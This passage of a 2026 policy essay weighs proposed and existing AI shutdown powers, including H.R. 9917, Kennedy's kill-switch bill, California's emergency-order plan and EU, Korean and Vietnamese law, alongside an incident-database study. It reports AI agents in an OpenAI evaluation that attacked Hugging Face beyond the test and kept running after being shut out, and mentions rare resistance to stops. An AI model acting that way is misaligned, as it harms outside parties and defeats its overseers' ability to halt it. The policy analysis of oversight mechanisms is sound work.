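OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or require to be in a controlled environment. The evaluation was still running, with tasks and a scoring program, and the agents appear to have attacked partly to learn how that program worked. On this reading, the evaluation still counts as testing no matter how far the agents strayed from it. The wording supports either side, and a company facing a shutdown order would take the dispute to court.

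One of the two models under test was also an unreleased research model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to others, which would exclude that model. That reading isn't certain, because the bill defines a covered system only by its computing cost, and OpenAI's commercial products would make it a covered company anyway.

The incident can't have shaped the copy of the bill on Lieu's website, which is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI did. That explains the poor fit, though the incident may have helped win support for the bill. An amendment could fix the problem by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

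Even a clear definition would not have protected Hugging Face. The Secretary must address an order to a particular company, and nobody connected the attack with OpenAI until days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. An order in late July could have made OpenAI look sooner for remaining copies of its research model, since the last copy was still running on 29 July.

Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law". But bypassing a model's safeguards, as the researchers did, doesn't fit any of the four definitions. The model had not pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and no one had reported deaths or damage. If H.R. 9917 had been law in June, officials would probably still have needed the export law.

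### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. The worst case Kennedy described was a model that improves itself until people can no longer control it.

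On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate did not vote on the bill. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad duties, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

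This objection only partly applies to H.R. 9917, because the bill's thresholds would exempt a doctor's practice and almost every software company. But if the practice's prescription software runs on a covered model, the software would stop when the model does, and the practice would need another way to check for dangerous drug combinations. Paul's example therefore supports having backups more than it supports rejecting a switch.

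### California's plan

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom returned to the idea of a compulsory shutdown capability. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked a state agency whether the law could require a "kill switch" for frontier models. Independent organisations would continually verify that the switch worked, which neither SB 1047 nor H.R. 9917 explicitly requires.

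The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. According to the official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident.

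Anadolu Agency gives the fullest account of the shutdown power, as relayed in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could issue an order only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate each order and update its guidance.

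Unlike H.R. 9917, this plan lets officials act before anything has happened. It would have fitted the government's stated case against Fable 5 better, but officials would have had to show compelling evidence of a catastrophe, and they never published any. The plan's orders also end when the danger does, which is an improvement on the federal bill, which sets no end date.

CalMatters describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain its system, while the Anadolu account mentions no refusal. Having to ask the company to act first would lose officials some time, but they would rarely need to give an order. Without that requirement, they could overrule a company that was already carrying out a careful wind-down.

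None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

The PAUSE Act, a California bill that Perez describes, proposed a much narrower shutdown for companion chatbots but failed in 2026. If a user expressed a credible crisis for a second time within 72 hours, the operator would have had to block the chatbot's replies until a human moderator reviewed the case. This was in effect a circuit breaker for one conversation, with a threshold, a time window and a person to reset it. The bill also shows how hard it is to make a halt harmless, because the user would have lost a companion in the middle of a crisis. It tried to soften this by forbidding operators to describe the pause as a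 punishment.

### Votes and other bills up to December

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory kill switches but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

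Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban would cover much of the testing and reporting that shutdown orders would rely on, though it doesn't clearly cover the orders themselves. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, which Lieu also favours.

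Other bills would pause AI development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, introduced in September, which would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems or release new ones. Systems already on the market could apparently keep running, but taken literally, the pause would stop developers from retraining them even to repair a dangerous fault. Both bills are in committee.

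### Laws already passed

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe state. Under Article 26(5), an organisation using such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Neither article would probably apply to the invoice agent, since the Act's high-risk uses are ones such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Both would probably apply to an agent that controls an insulin pump.

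Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so an organisation has to check which date applies to its system.

The Act is the only instrument in the table that requires the stop to leave the system in a safe state, but it doesn't define that state. It also gives no public authority control of the stop button. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the system. But the company may have up to fifteen working days to comply, which is too long if an agent is attacking a hospital. For general-purpose models, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with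 fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea has the reverse arrangement. Under Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can tell a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister for science can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could tell a company to activate one it never built. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no institution to support it. The power also applies only to imminent danger to life or body, which would exclude a financial fraud and probably the attack on Hugging Face. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the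 shutdown but doesn't require it.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension.

### How rare binding stop duties are

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. Seven contain a binding duty to stop a system, a duty to make stopping possible, or a power to order a stop. Of these, only the laws of the EU, Korea and Vietnam apply to a system in operation. The other four concern services or their use. Two Chinese measures allow regulators to suspend a service, a newer Korean law allows an order to end a violation, and a California law on labelling AI content requires providers to revoke the licences of customers who remove the labelling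 function.

Binding rules on stopping are scarce, but Perez's count of seven in forty makes them look scarcer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, passed within eighteen months to deal with one problem. If they are counted as one, the share is seven of 28. Another nine are technical standards or company frameworks, which rarely bind anyone, and without them the share is seven of 19. Perez also left out laws on activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, under which officials can already take driverless cars off the road.

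In their voluntary frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each promise to delay or withhold development or release in some circumstances, but none promises to build a way to stop a model that is already running. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's most serious level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, where development continued.

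### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Its May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop a coding scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed beforehand and decided the hard cases personally.

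Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the cases, about 80%. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies withdrawing a product. Agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Only 32 were automatic or built-in technical stops.

The 80% includes harms that companies responded to afterwards, because Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as "no stop". Many of the reported harms, such as a published deepfake, are complete almost as soon as they begin. The database also misses most successful stops, because a halt that prevents harm seldom makes the news.

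For each incident without a stop, the models coded whether one would have been feasible. In 340 cases, somebody had the means and didn't use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Perez attributes 506 of these gaps to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology. The two models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents. The coding rules also counted harmful content spread through platforms as a legal gap, which accounts for much of the 506.

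By contrast, among agents, meaning systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, the technology to stop them was missing in 30 cases and the authority in five. Half of those 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents of the kind H.R. 9917 targets. Resistance to a stop appears in only two of the 1,213 incidents, all of which predate the July attack. These small numbers give some support for making companies build a working stop rather than giving officials the power to order one, since an order achieves nothing where the technology to carry it out is missing.

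### Whether the state should be able to order a halt

Supporters of a state shutdown power argue that companies can't always be trusted to stop themselves. A developer that would lose $55 million a day has a strong reason to hope that an alarm is false. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, probably without considering revenue, which suggests that an honest company can also misjudge the danger. But an official would have had less information than the staff, and would first have had to learn of the alert.

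The events of June support a different argument, that officials will intervene whether or not a law provides for it. Besides issuing the order against Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and the company complied under protest. Perez notes that an executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive had given nobody the power to halt a model. The government therefore relied on an export rule and voluntary agreements, neither of which specified what evidence officials needed or how a company could object. A dedicated law would at least set out both, and Anthropic itself has accepted such a power if the process is fair.

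A mistaken order, however, does harm on a national scale. Suppose that halting a widely used model for a week costs its developer and customers $2 billion. If the order might prevent a catastrophe costing $200 billion, it is worthwhile once the chance of that catastrophe exceeds 1%. If it could prevent only $100 million of damage, the minimum in H.R. 9917's damage test, a full halt would not be worthwhile even if the damage were certain. Three of the bill's four kinds of incident have no minimum, so the bill's limits on halts depend almost entirely on how the Secretary interprets "proportionate". California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure is a firmer standard for a court to enforce.

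A government could also abuse this power, for example to punish a company it disliked. In June, officials complained about Anthropic's attitude as well as its model. Under H.R. 9917, the official who gave the order would also be the one to reconsider it. The information companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might learn the reasons for an order only through Congress. Requiring a court to confirm the order within a few days would be a better safeguard and would still let officials act first.

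Someone who wants to stop an AI system for reasons the law didn't intend can also exploit a new power to shut it down. The American proposals are fairly safe from this because officials would send an order to the company, which would shut the system down itself. A forger would have to deceive the company's staff, who can call the department to check. A direct link from a government office to the model would be faster, but it would give intruders a much better target.

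The strongest practical objection is that an order works best on large American companies, which would often cooperate anyway, and not at all on a criminal running a downloaded model abroad. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a stop wherever someone can halt an agent, along with emergency orders to infrastructure operators such as cloud providers. Perez also warns that courts and agencies are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. If an agent does its damage in an afternoon, three federal departments will not have time to consult one another first.

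Government orders suit dangers that last for days, such as a flawed aircraft design. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. It let the aircraft return in November 2020, after specifying the software change and other corrections each one needed before its next flight. H.R. 9917 has no step for specifying corrections, so a company could fully comply with a shutdown order and still not know what it had to fix before switching the model back on.
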